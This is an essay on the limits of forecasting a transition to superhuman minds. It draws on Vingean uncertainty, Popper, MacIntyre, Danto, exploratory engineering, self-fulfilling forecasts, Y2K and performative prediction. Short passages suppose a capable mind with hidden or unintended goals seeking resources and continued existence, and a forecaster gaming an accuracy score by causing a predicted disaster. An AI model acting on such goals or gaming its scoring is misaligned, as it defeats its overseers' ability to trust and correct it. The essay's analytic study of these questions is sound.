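The claim that people can't predict more capable minds is partly true, because a chess player can't predict every move of a stronger player. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves and so would be at least as good at chess. The argument resembles Karl Popper's, that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it.

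It doesn't follow that the weaker player also has no idea how the game will end. Yudkowsky was once close to drawing that conclusion. In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, he answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He later worked out the flaw in that inference.

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the move he himself thinks best, whichever of them is moving. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change his guess about any single move, but it does make him expect Kasparov to win.

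Another of Yudkowsky's examples resembles Bostrom's traveller, whose arrival is easier to predict than her whereabouts along the way. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can be confident that they will arrive without predicting the turns or even knowing where in the city they start. But he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and drives and plans well enough to get him there. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, greater driving skill would not make his arrival any more likely.

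The Arbital entry calls this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty. As a mind becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome. The entry illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves. On any single turn you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but you should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue.

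Suppose that on each of forty turns you give a 50% chance to the move Deep Blue would actually make. RandomBlue then has only about one chance in a trillion of matching Deep Blue every time, and a single blunder can lose a game. A move you thought unlikely is probably a bad one if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, its search has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed.

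This refutes the premise that unpredictable choices must have unpredictable results. A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* gives a much simpler counterexample. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

### What knowing the goal leaves out

Each of these predictions works because the observer knows the goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal can predict less, but may still be able to predict something. Arbital suggests that someone who found a well-designed alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables moved electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy, materials and continued existence, so a capable mind might well seek these whatever else it wanted. According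 to a post for the technology think tank IEET, such shared sub-goals would make superintelligent machines slightly more predictable. Some philosophers doubt that the tendency to seek them is strong.

Chess is also unusually constrained. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but can be sure that it won't knock the board over. In the wider world, nobody has a complete list of the available actions, so a superhuman mind's best way to reach its goal might be one that people would not recognise as possible.

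The explainer *What is Vingean uncertainty?* notes that correctly predicting that a mind will achieve its goal reveals little about the side effects. This seriously limits forecasts of how a society will change. Forecasters in 1895 knew that travellers wanted to get to places quickly and cheaply, but they could not have predicted the resulting traffic jams and parking problems from that alone.

### Unknown and unknowable

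Two months before the symposium, Dan Clemmensen stated a strict form of the event horizon thesis on the same mailing list. He held that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence, except those ruled out by the laws of physics. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could. Clemmensen answered that he could look it up or ask an expert.

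He had no comparable expert on superintelligence to ask. But this only shows that people lacked the knowledge in 1998, and the thesis requires that they could never get it. Bostrom made this point in the symposium, writing that calling the far side unpredictable means both that we know little about it and that we cannot get such knowledge. The first claim is easy to believe. Evidence for the second would have to rule out every method of inference that anyone might develop before the transition, and neither the goldfish comparison nor the chess example comes close to doing that.

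He also argued that if people can't anticipate how their actions now will affect what comes after the transition, they have no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. Someone who believed this could still prefer to avoid the transition and keep the familiar present, but if they went ahead, they would have no grounds for choosing one way of doing it over another. Anyone who recommends a safer route through the transition is therefore relying on some knowledge of where it leads. This does not prove the thesis false, since people may really be unable to anticipate those effects.

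Vinge wrote in 1993 that people were free to set the initial conditions of the transition to superhuman minds, much as a small push can start an avalanche, but that the right push might not be clear. In his reply to Hanson, he called speculation about such minds "a matter of life and death" if the transition was gradual.

### Predicting from the values in control

Bostrom also proposed a way to make the forecast. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligent minds, or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. With very advanced technology, those minds could then reshape the world to suit their values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out what world each would lead to. Bostrom called the possible courses of development "tracks". Once on a track, events would continue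 to the end state that the dominant value favoured most.

This is the airport example on a much larger scale, and it has the same requirements. Bostrom acknowledged that a superintelligence could have values its makers did not intend, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. If such mistakes are easy to make, the makers' values are a poor guide to the machine's. He also noted that knowing what a superintelligence values may not be enough to picture the future it would create. Someone certain that the future would maximize pleasure would still have to work out what physical arrangement does so, and might be unable to imagine what living in it would be like.

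The method has more trouble if several powers with different values compete. An observer can predict that Kasparov will beat Mr. G because Kasparov is clearly stronger, but can't predict who will win between two equally strong players, even knowing what both want. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent powers, but if there were, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. For example, an economist may be able to predict that competition will push ten firms' prices down towards their costs without knowing which firms will survive. Hanson later applied this kind of reasoning to a society of copied human minds in his book *The Age of Em*.

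### Limits that bind any mind

Nielsen suggested starting with what no mind could do, however capable. Like Bostrom, he counted ruling out even a few futures as progress. If relativity is correct, a signal that travelled faster than light could also carry messages into the past, which is one reason physicists think such signals are impossible. In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen took this as a sign that people could discover many more limits on future technology without new physics.

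Prediction has physical limits too. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An initial error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks after 12 bounces. A superhuman mind that could only watch the ball would be no better than a person at predicting its path much beyond those 12 bounces.

Some of these limits constrain institutions. If nothing travels faster than light, a settlement at the nearest star beyond the Sun would have to wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth, so no government here could manage its daily affairs. But the settlement could still be a democracy, a dictatorship or a single mind. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve after the arrival of a dominant AI. He wrote that twentieth-century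 science had shown how difficult it was to forecast them even in existing society.

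## Whether future knowledge can be foreseen

The philosopher Karl Popper believed that nobody could predict the course of history, even if no superhuman mind ever appeared, because history depends on discoveries that people have yet to make. He was arguing against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns that scholars can use to predict what comes next. His best-known target was Karl Marx, who held that feudalism gives way to capitalism, and capitalism to socialism. Popper criticised historicism in articles in 1944 and 1945, but he did not claim to have refuted it until the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*.

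### Popper's argument

Popper argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that no theory of history can work the way theoretical physics does.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

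Popper thought the decisive step in his argument was the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". For example, if a physicist works out, with good evidence, the theory that her colleagues will accept in ten years, she has the theory today, so it is no longer future knowledge.

According to McDonough, Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, though he accepted that many people might doubt the proof's significance. Roughly, what a computer prints tomorrow depends on all the calculations it does before then, including any it does to make the prediction. To get the answer early, it would have to go through those calculations faster than it actually does them. A machine can predict some of its results,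 such as the output of a routine it has run many times, but not all of them. Popper applied the same reasoning to a whole society of scientists.

The proof applies only to predicting oneself, so it doesn't rule out prediction by an outsider who already has the knowledge. In eighteenth-century Japan, scholars who read Dutch medical books could make good guesses about what Japanese doctors would later learn, because European doctors already knew it. Countries that industrialised late could similarly use Britain as a guide to what they would learn. But no such outsider exists when a transition is new to the whole world.

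The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow. If knowledge strongly influences history, then unpredictable knowledge makes some of history unpredictable, but perhaps not all of it. Popper accepted that economists could predict that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. Asimov's forecast that mass car ownership would lead to a shortage of parking has this form. Popper's argument rules out a complete outline of the future, but it doesn't establish how far ahead narrower forecasts can reach.

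A different objection, from McDonough, is that the premise about history concerns human knowledge in general, while the premise about prediction concerns only scientific knowledge. Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*, claimed to grasp a culture's destiny intuitively, in a way that new science would not affect. McDonough illustrates the idea with a 13-year-old thief who sincerely promises to reform. His uncle, a policeman for 35 years, doubts that he will, and the boy soon robs a church collection box. The example shows that new information sometimes changes little, but the uncle is relying on ordinary experience of many similar boys, not on a sense of destiny. Nobody has comparable experience of societies going through a transition for the first time.

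### The invention of the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example of Popper's. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre argues that to predict an invention you have to say what it is, and if the invention is essentially a radically new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

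People predicted flying machines long before anyone built one, but MacIntyre does not accept this as a counterexample. Anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two, so the flying machine was a new concept but not a radically new one. This reply saves the argument but narrows it, because a great many inventions combine familiar things. The car, for example, was a carriage with an engine. The word "jaywalker" did not exist in 1895, but a New Yorker then would have understood a law against crossing the street in the wrong place.

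Quantum mechanics is a better example of a radically new concept. Nobody in 1895 could have described it by combining the ideas of the day, and much of modern electronics depends on it. Even when an invention depends on such a concept, a forecaster can sometimes describe what it will do without knowing how it will work. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them.

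MacIntyre adds an argument from mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every formula in a rich enough system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no program could identify even some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church's theorem only rules out a program that is right about every formula. A program could still identify some formulas that have proofs, or estimate the odds that a formula has one.

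### Other sources of unpredictability

Radically new concepts are one of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre finds in social life. The other three would remain even if knowledge stopped growing.

People can't predict their own decisions before they make them. A well-informed observer may do better, but she can't predict her own decisions either, and some of them may affect the people she is watching. How much this matters depends on her influence. It is a serious problem for a finance minister trying to predict how companies will react to a budget he has not yet written, but it hardly matters to someone privately guessing how a distant town will vote.

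People also try to outguess one another and hide what they know. MacIntyre thinks game theory, the mathematical study of such contests, is of limited help because real contests have no fixed set of players or boundaries. He mentions a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg that a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost the battle. The player knows from the start how long the battle will last, which units will take part and where they will fight, while Lee did not know there would be a Battle of Gettysburg.

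The last source is chance, such as the cold that Napoleon had at Waterloo.

Unpredictable events can still have causes. MacIntyre imagines computers that make decisions and compete with one another. Engineers could explain everything that happened inside each machine, yet the machines could not predict their own discoveries or what their rivals would do.

He also lists four things that make social life predictable. People coordinate their days, so an office worker can expect someone to answer the telephone in another office. Statistical regularities can hold even when nobody knows the cause. Nature constrains everyone, for example through disease and the need for protein. Society also has causal regularities, such as the link between class and educational opportunity in nineteenth- and twentieth-century Britain and Germany.

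A radical transition doesn't change the laws of nature, but it can change everything else. Factories changed the working day, and the population forecast of 1960 failed because family size fell within about a generation. According to *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of MacIntyre's book, he thinks the best social science resembles proverbs because its generalisations are usually true, but nobody can say exactly when they will fail.

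### Descriptions that come later

Historians often describe events in ways that nobody could have known to be correct at the time. The philosopher Arthur Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a description of an event that refers to later events, such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens and writes it all down. The Chronicler would record that rebels in Prague threw royal officials out of a window in 1618. But he could not record that the Thirty Years War had begun, because he could not know that the fighting would last until 1648.

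However, forecasters can predict something without knowing that it will happen. A pessimist in Prague could have predicted thirty years of war, given it a one in twenty chance, and been right. Danto's example shows that no one can know whether some descriptions are true until later events happen, but any forecast is uncertain in this way.

*What did Danto show?* distinguishes this from cases where the facts are already settled but people lack the concept to describe them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in Wales. They walked among scored rocks and perched boulders without noticing these signs of a past glacier. Darwin later wrote that the valley told its story at least as plainly as a burnt-down house.

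A missing concept is a more serious problem for a forecaster than an unsettled fact. The pessimist in Prague could put odds on a long war, but people can't put odds on an outcome they can't describe. Collecting more information about the present may not help, just as examining the rocks carefully didn't give Darwin and Sedgwick the concept they lacked.

*What did Danto show?* nevertheless considers such cases to have little practical importance, because everyone already knows that new concepts may overturn present explanations, and people usually arrive at those concepts by continuing to investigate. That is reasonable for historians and scientists, who can wait. *Danto's Dialectic* even reads Danto as showing that the apparent barriers to historical knowledge make that knowledge possible. Historians benefit from coming later, but anyone preparing for a transition has to act before the better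 description exists.

However, Louis Mink, another philosopher of history, pointed out that the same event may be predictable under one description and not under another. People can predict that a famine will lead to migration without knowing how many will leave, when, or where they will go. Similarly, an observer in 1895 could have predicted that faster transport would let people live further from work without imagining a drive-in cinema.

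### What people can predict about discoveries

Popper's argument is strongest against predicting the content of a discovery. Predicting that someone will make the discovery is often easier. MacIntyre himself accepts as a statistical regularity that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to finish sequencing human DNA by 2005, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. Nobody could have written out the sequence in 1990, but the planners knew what form the answer would take and could measure how much of it they had, which isn't true of every scientific problem.

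People can also forecast totals without knowing the discoveries behind them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years, and it roughly did. He did not have to describe each manufacturing improvement that would make this possible.

Another approach is to describe a device before anyone can build it. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler, an engineer, on what he calls exploratory engineering. This method uses the first stage of ordinary design to work out some of what future technology could do. His example is the space rocket. In the early twentieth century nobody had the engineering and metalworking skills to build one, but the physics of rocket propulsion was already well understood.

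The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the main equation in 1903. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, it is:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching a low orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance. An engine that burns hydrogen can expel exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket's starting mass must then be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times its final mass, so about 88% of the starting mass must be propellant. This is difficult but possible, and dropping empty tanks on the way up makes it easier. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published the equation.

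This method avoids Popper's objection because it relies only on existing knowledge. Later discoveries might provide better ways to reach orbit, but they would not stop a sound design from working unless they overturned the physics behind it. The method therefore sets a minimum for what future technology could do, but not a maximum.

Drexler also calls this approach theoretical applied science. Bostrom considers it arguably the best way to find out whether an imagined technology is feasible, though it won't always give a definite answer. His Technological Completion Conjecture says that if research continues, it will eventually yield "all important basic capabilities" that technology could provide. He reasons that if researchers neglect one route to a capability, they may find another, or general progress may eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

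Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a technology is physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if an important capability depends on a single technology that people could develop but never do. The conjecture is hard to test because it sets no deadline. If a capability has not arrived after a thousand years of research, a supporter can say that it is still to come.

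### From capabilities to responses

These methods help much less in forecasting how society will respond. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson praises Drexler's work on nanotechnology, by which Drexler means manufacturing with atomic precision. Hanson thinks Drexler is right about what physics allows and probably right about some of the economic effects, such as shorter supply chains. But he points out that this doesn't help much in predicting when it will happen. Twenty-seven years after Drexler's first book, Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way and had one to three centuries to go. A reader objected that progress could be much faster if machine intelligence did much of the work.

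Hanson was more critical of Drexler's forecast that sudden abundance would leave most people feeling they had enough, with little reason to fight. He replied that most economists had long ago rejected the idea that people stop wanting more once they are rich. Hanson was also forecasting how people would respond, but he relied on evidence of how they had behaved as they became richer, which calculations about atoms could not have provided.

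A new discovery usually adds to what people can do, so earlier forecasts of what is possible remain correct. But it may also change which capabilities people choose to use, and so make forecasts of use wrong. An engineer who said in 1900 that large passenger airships were possible would have been right, but passengers later chose aeroplanes. According to Bostrom, the use of a capability may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, on individual choices and on chance.

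No one could have used the rocket equation to predict how Americans would react when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and voted money for science teaching. Someone who knew about the rivalry between the two countries could have predicted a strong reaction, but would have needed to understand American politics to guess its form.

Popper's argument also explains less than it might seem to about why forecasts of how societies respond to technology fail. The petrol car already existed in 1895. Later inventions mattered, including the methods that made cars cheap, but forecasters' main failure was not working out how people would live once most families had a car.

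### Whether institutions count as new knowledge

A society may respond to a technology by inventing new institutions. It isn't obvious that Popper's argument covers these, since a new kind of company is not a scientific theory. Bostrom, however, counts institutions as technology in a broad sense, along with double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. MacIntyre's version of the argument applies to any radically new concept, including Athenian tragedy and Martin Luther's doctrine of salvation by faith alone. On his view, whether the argument covers an institution depends on whether people could have described it using concepts they already had.

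People could conceive of the limited company long before it became common. Its shareholders can lose the money they put in, but not the rest of their property. Britain made this arrangement generally available in the 1850s, but Adam Smith had already discussed companies that worked this way in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. He thought that without special privileges they could succeed only in businesses that followed a routine, such as banking, insurance, canals and water supply. Smith understood the institution but greatly underestimated how far it would spread. He could hardly have anticipated steam railways, which needed more money than a few partners could usually raise.

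Much of the welfare state was also imaginable long before it existed. In 1792 Thomas Paine proposed that the British government pay poor people £6 a year from age fifty and £10 from age sixty, and give money to poor families with children. Between 1883 and 1889 Germany's conservative chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced compulsory insurance against sickness, accidents and old age, partly to draw workers away from socialism. Paine could not have foreseen that a conservative would introduce measures similar to his in order to weaken a movement that did not exist in 1792.

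Some institutions do depend on new knowledge in Popper's sense. To stay solvent, a pension fund needs estimates of how long people of each age are likely to live. The astronomer Edmond Halley published one of the first good tables of such estimates in 1693. A writer in 1600 could have proposed pensions for everyone over sixty, but would have struggled to estimate their cost.

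## Forecasts that change the response they describe

People can hear a forecast about themselves and act on it, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. A reflexive forecast changes the behaviour it describes once people know about it. It is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely. Forecasts could have these effects even in a society that never discovered anything new, so this problem is separate from the one Popper raised.

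### Merton's bank run

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) illustrated the idea with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing, but factory workers hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. Banks lend out much of what people deposit, so they can't repay everyone at once, and a depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. The withdrawals cause the bank to fail within two days.

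Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a bank that would have lasted for years fails because a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right. A forecaster's successes may therefore partly reflect the forecasts' influence on events.

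Merton's main real example was racial exclusion. White members of American trade unions kept black workers out because they saw them as strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other ways into those jobs, so many accepted work during strikes. As evidence that the exclusion came first, he noted that black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit black members.

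Merton had described the opposite case in a 1936 essay. Marx predicted that wealth would become concentrated and workers poorer, but socialists who spread this prediction also encouraged workers to organise, and unions then slowed the process. Merton later called this a "suicidal prophecy". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, notes that Popper called a prediction's influence on events the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents tried to escape an oracle's prophecy and so helped to fulfil it.

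Some forecasters hope people will prevent what they forecast. The scientists who in 1960 predicted a population doomsday recommended a lower birth rate, and Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about superhuman AI, partly to prompt action. If people do act and the disaster doesn't come, it may be hard to tell whether the forecast was any good.

### The year 2000 bug

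The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is a very large-scale example of this difficulty. Early programmers saved memory by writing years with two digits, so a program might read 00 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears that power and water supplies would fail and that banks would lose their records of savings and debts. By one estimate, governments and businesses spent $500 billion worldwide on repairs and preparations. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem recorded hundreds of computer problems in the United States after the date change, but no serious disruption. We would expect this outcome if the warnings had worked, but also if the threat had always been small.

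Some of the failures that did occur show that the bug could be dangerous. According to Gulf Times, a computer system at nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth in January 2000, after working well for a decade. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening, and the hospitals told women at high risk that they needed no further tests. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, reports that American intelligence satellites were out of action for hours. He also quotes an IT manager at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, who said that the tills and parts of the supply chain would have stopped without repairs. The manager was defending his department's spending, but he was also in a good position to know whether the tills would have failed.

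Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. Italy, eastern Europe and many small businesses had done little to prepare, he says, yet they had hardly any trouble. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, when many organisations' accounts would already run into 2000. No one reported a critical failure that year, and Quiggin thinks this should have lowered expectations of failures in 2000. The lack of failures was useful but imperfect evidence, because organisations had already repaired many of their systems.

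Forecasts of failures in embedded systems, the processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations, were much too high. Thomas cites tests from 1997 in which typical systems failed 5% of the time and complex ones 50% or more. According to the Senate committee, forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but analysis of tests from the last three months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. Forecasters mainly misjudged the machines, and people's response to the warning doesn't explain the error.

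Italy is weaker evidence that Y2K was a false alarm than it first appears. In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, Umpleby (2001) reports learning at a conference of Y2K managers that January that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and important businesses, apparently without anyone telling the government. When Italy's Y2K coordinator began asking the utilities about their progress, they answered, "It's been fixed." Goodwin adds that the £1.6 million Italy supposedly spent covered only the coordinator's office and left out billions spent by government departments and businesses.

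Russia spent far less than Britain, but its engineers ran some power plants by hand, and American and European organisations helped repair essential equipment. Countries that started late could also learn from earlier starters which equipment was vulnerable. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait and do the same. It could have, but this strategy only works if other countries start earlier.

Small businesses are better evidence for his view. Of the more than 23 million in the United States, many had not prepared, yet few reported failures. Surveys before the date change also found that over 70% of companies had already experienced Y2K glitches, nearly all of which the public never noticed. This suggests that the bug was widespread, but that most organisations could have waited for something to break and then fixed it. But some problems may have stayed hidden. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired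 the Senate committee, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about theirs.

The evidence suggests that repairs prevented some serious failures, but that forecasters exaggerated how many machines were vulnerable and how hard they would be to fix. It doesn't show how much of the $500 billion was worth spending. Quiggin found no official cost-benefit analysis in Australia or the United States, and he thinks the incentives explain both the spending and the lack of interest in evaluating it afterwards. Managers risked blame for any failure if they recommended waiting, but if they recommended repairs and the New Year passed without trouble, they could credit the repairs.

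An engineer can tell whether a warning about a single computer helped prevent a failure or was a false alarm by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy. Nobody can run this test on a society, so the best substitute is to compare places that responded differently. But it is easy to misjudge how much each place did, as happened with Italy.

Forecasters also made that mistake before the date. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reports that in September 1999 the Senate committee worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries. The committee later admitted that it had underestimated how much repair work countries could do in the last two months and how hard multinational companies would push their host countries to prepare. Both were errors in forecasting how people would respond to a warning they had all heard.

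Reassuring forecasts about Y2K caused trouble too. By November 1999 the American government had good reason to expect few disruptions abroad. But officials had long said they wanted to prevent panic, and Umpleby notes that when they announced that systems were ready, people couldn't tell whether the officials were being honest or trying to keep them calm.

### Whether a published forecast can be correct

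A public forecast can be correct by more than luck even when people react to it, because a forecaster who knows how they will react can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon showed it the same year in a paper on election polls.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the share of people who will oppose a new technology. Call the published share x and the share who actually oppose it y, and suppose that

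y = 0.7 − 0.4x

Here people are less likely to join the opposition if they hear that it is already large, perhaps because they think it can manage without them. If the forecaster publishes 70%, only 42% oppose the technology. If she then corrects the forecast to 42%, opposition rises to about 53%. To find a forecast that will be right after publication, she sets y equal to x:

x = 0.7 − 0.4x

1.4x = 0.7

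x = 0.5

If the forecaster publicly predicts that 50% will oppose the technology, then 50% will oppose it. Mathematicians call 50% a fixed point here, because the reaction to the forecast matches the forecast.

A fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast causes only a small change in behaviour. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the actual share up the side, both running from 0 to 1, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The reaction curve can't start below the diagonal, since no share is less than 0, or end above it, since no share is more than 1. A curve with no breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

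The result can fail if behaviour changes abruptly at some value of the forecast. Suppose the government will act on the public's concerns, for example by passing strict safety rules, only if the published forecast of opposition is 30% or more. If it acts, 10% of people will oppose the technology, and if it doesn't, 60% will. Any forecast below 30% will therefore be far too low, and any other will be far too high. No published number can be correct, even though the forecaster knows exactly what everyone will do.

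She could still publish a conditional forecast that opposition will be 60% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts. Suppose instead that the chance of the government acting rises gradually, from zero at a forecast of 20% to certainty at 40%. A forecast of about 31% would then be correct on average, but actual opposition would always be either 60% or 10%.

More than one forecast can also be correct. Merton's depositors leave their money in the bank if they hear that nobody will withdraw, and rush to withdraw it if they hear that everybody will. Either forecast would be right if the depositors believed it. Knowing exactly how they would react doesn't tell a forecaster which one to publish, and her choice helps to decide whether the bank survives.

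In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets in which people are uncertain about the future. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

### When the reaction itself changes

The forecaster could calculate the 50% figure only because she knew the reaction function, the equation that links people's behaviour to the forecast. If the true coefficient were 0.8 instead of 0.4, publishing 50% would lead to 30% opposition. Pollsters can learn something about reactions from past elections, but before a radical transition, nobody has seen how people react to forecasts of one, and the transition may change their reactions.

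The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. In several countries, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists thought governments could accept more inflation in return for more jobs. But the pattern depended partly on people not expecting the inflation. If a government raised inflation as a deliberate policy, workers and companies would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs would disappear. In the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

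Lucas concluded that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another. He proposed modeling things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and using them to work out how people would respond to a new policy. This helps with a change in interest rates, but less with a radical transition, which by definition changes the technology and may change people's preferences too.

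### Performative prediction

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machine learning, because a program's predictions often affect the people they describe. In *Performative Prediction*, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguish stable prediction rules from optimal ones. A rule is stable if it is the best rule for the data that appear after people react to it. A rule is optimal if no other rule would have a lower average error once people had reacted to that one instead.

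Suppose a lender forecasts each borrower's chance of default, x, and charges more interest when x is higher. Higher payments make default more likely, so the actual chance is, say, 0.2 + 0.5x. A forecast of 40% is stable, because 40% of the borrowers given that forecast then default.

A common way to score forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. The lender's average error at 40% is 0.24. If it forecasts 0% instead, 20% of borrowers default and the average error is 0.20. By this measure the optimal forecast is that nobody will default, even though a fifth of borrowers do, because the lower interest rate makes them easier to predict.

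The difference matters when someone rewards forecasters for accuracy. In this example the reward happens to favour borrowers, but a forecaster might also score well by causing a disaster that she had predicted with certainty. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2023) looked for scoring methods that avoid this. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster has limited influence, a suitable method can bring her highest-scoring report as close as desired to a stable one. They proved that no method can do this in general when there are more than two outcomes.

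Perdomo and colleagues also studied companies that repeatedly retrain a program on data its last version influenced. They proved that retraining leads to a stable rule if the data respond weakly enough to the program and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the opposition example, each error is 0.4 times the size of the last, so repeated forecasts soon settle near 50%. If the coefficient were 1.2, each error would be larger than the last, and the forecasts would move away from the fixed point even though it still existed.

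Stable rules can be far from optimal when people react strongly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic found conditions under which a company can search for the optimal rule efficiently. Researchers can also measure some reactions directly. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results, and found that the top result lost a large share of its clicks when it moved down even one place. They could compare different arrangements because people search the web many times a day, whereas a society goes through a particular transition only once.

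### How expecting advanced AI might change its course

Expectations about AI could be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. The philosopher Jedlička (2026) emphasises the self-defeating kind in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He defines a "social singularity" as a break in social life, caused by expecting a technological singularity, that is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. It could happen before the technological singularity and might prevent it.

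Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could lead to such a break. People respond to what they believe AI will do, whether or not they are right, and movements can turn those beliefs into organised action. Those whose income depends on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by a movement of people who have lost work or independence. Early decisions can also become hard to reverse. His example is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict between railways with different track widths. AI will probably spread at different speeds in different countries because their laws and welfare systems differ. Some people may also become attached to AI companions, while others resist systems that seem to limit their freedom, a reaction psychologists call reactance.

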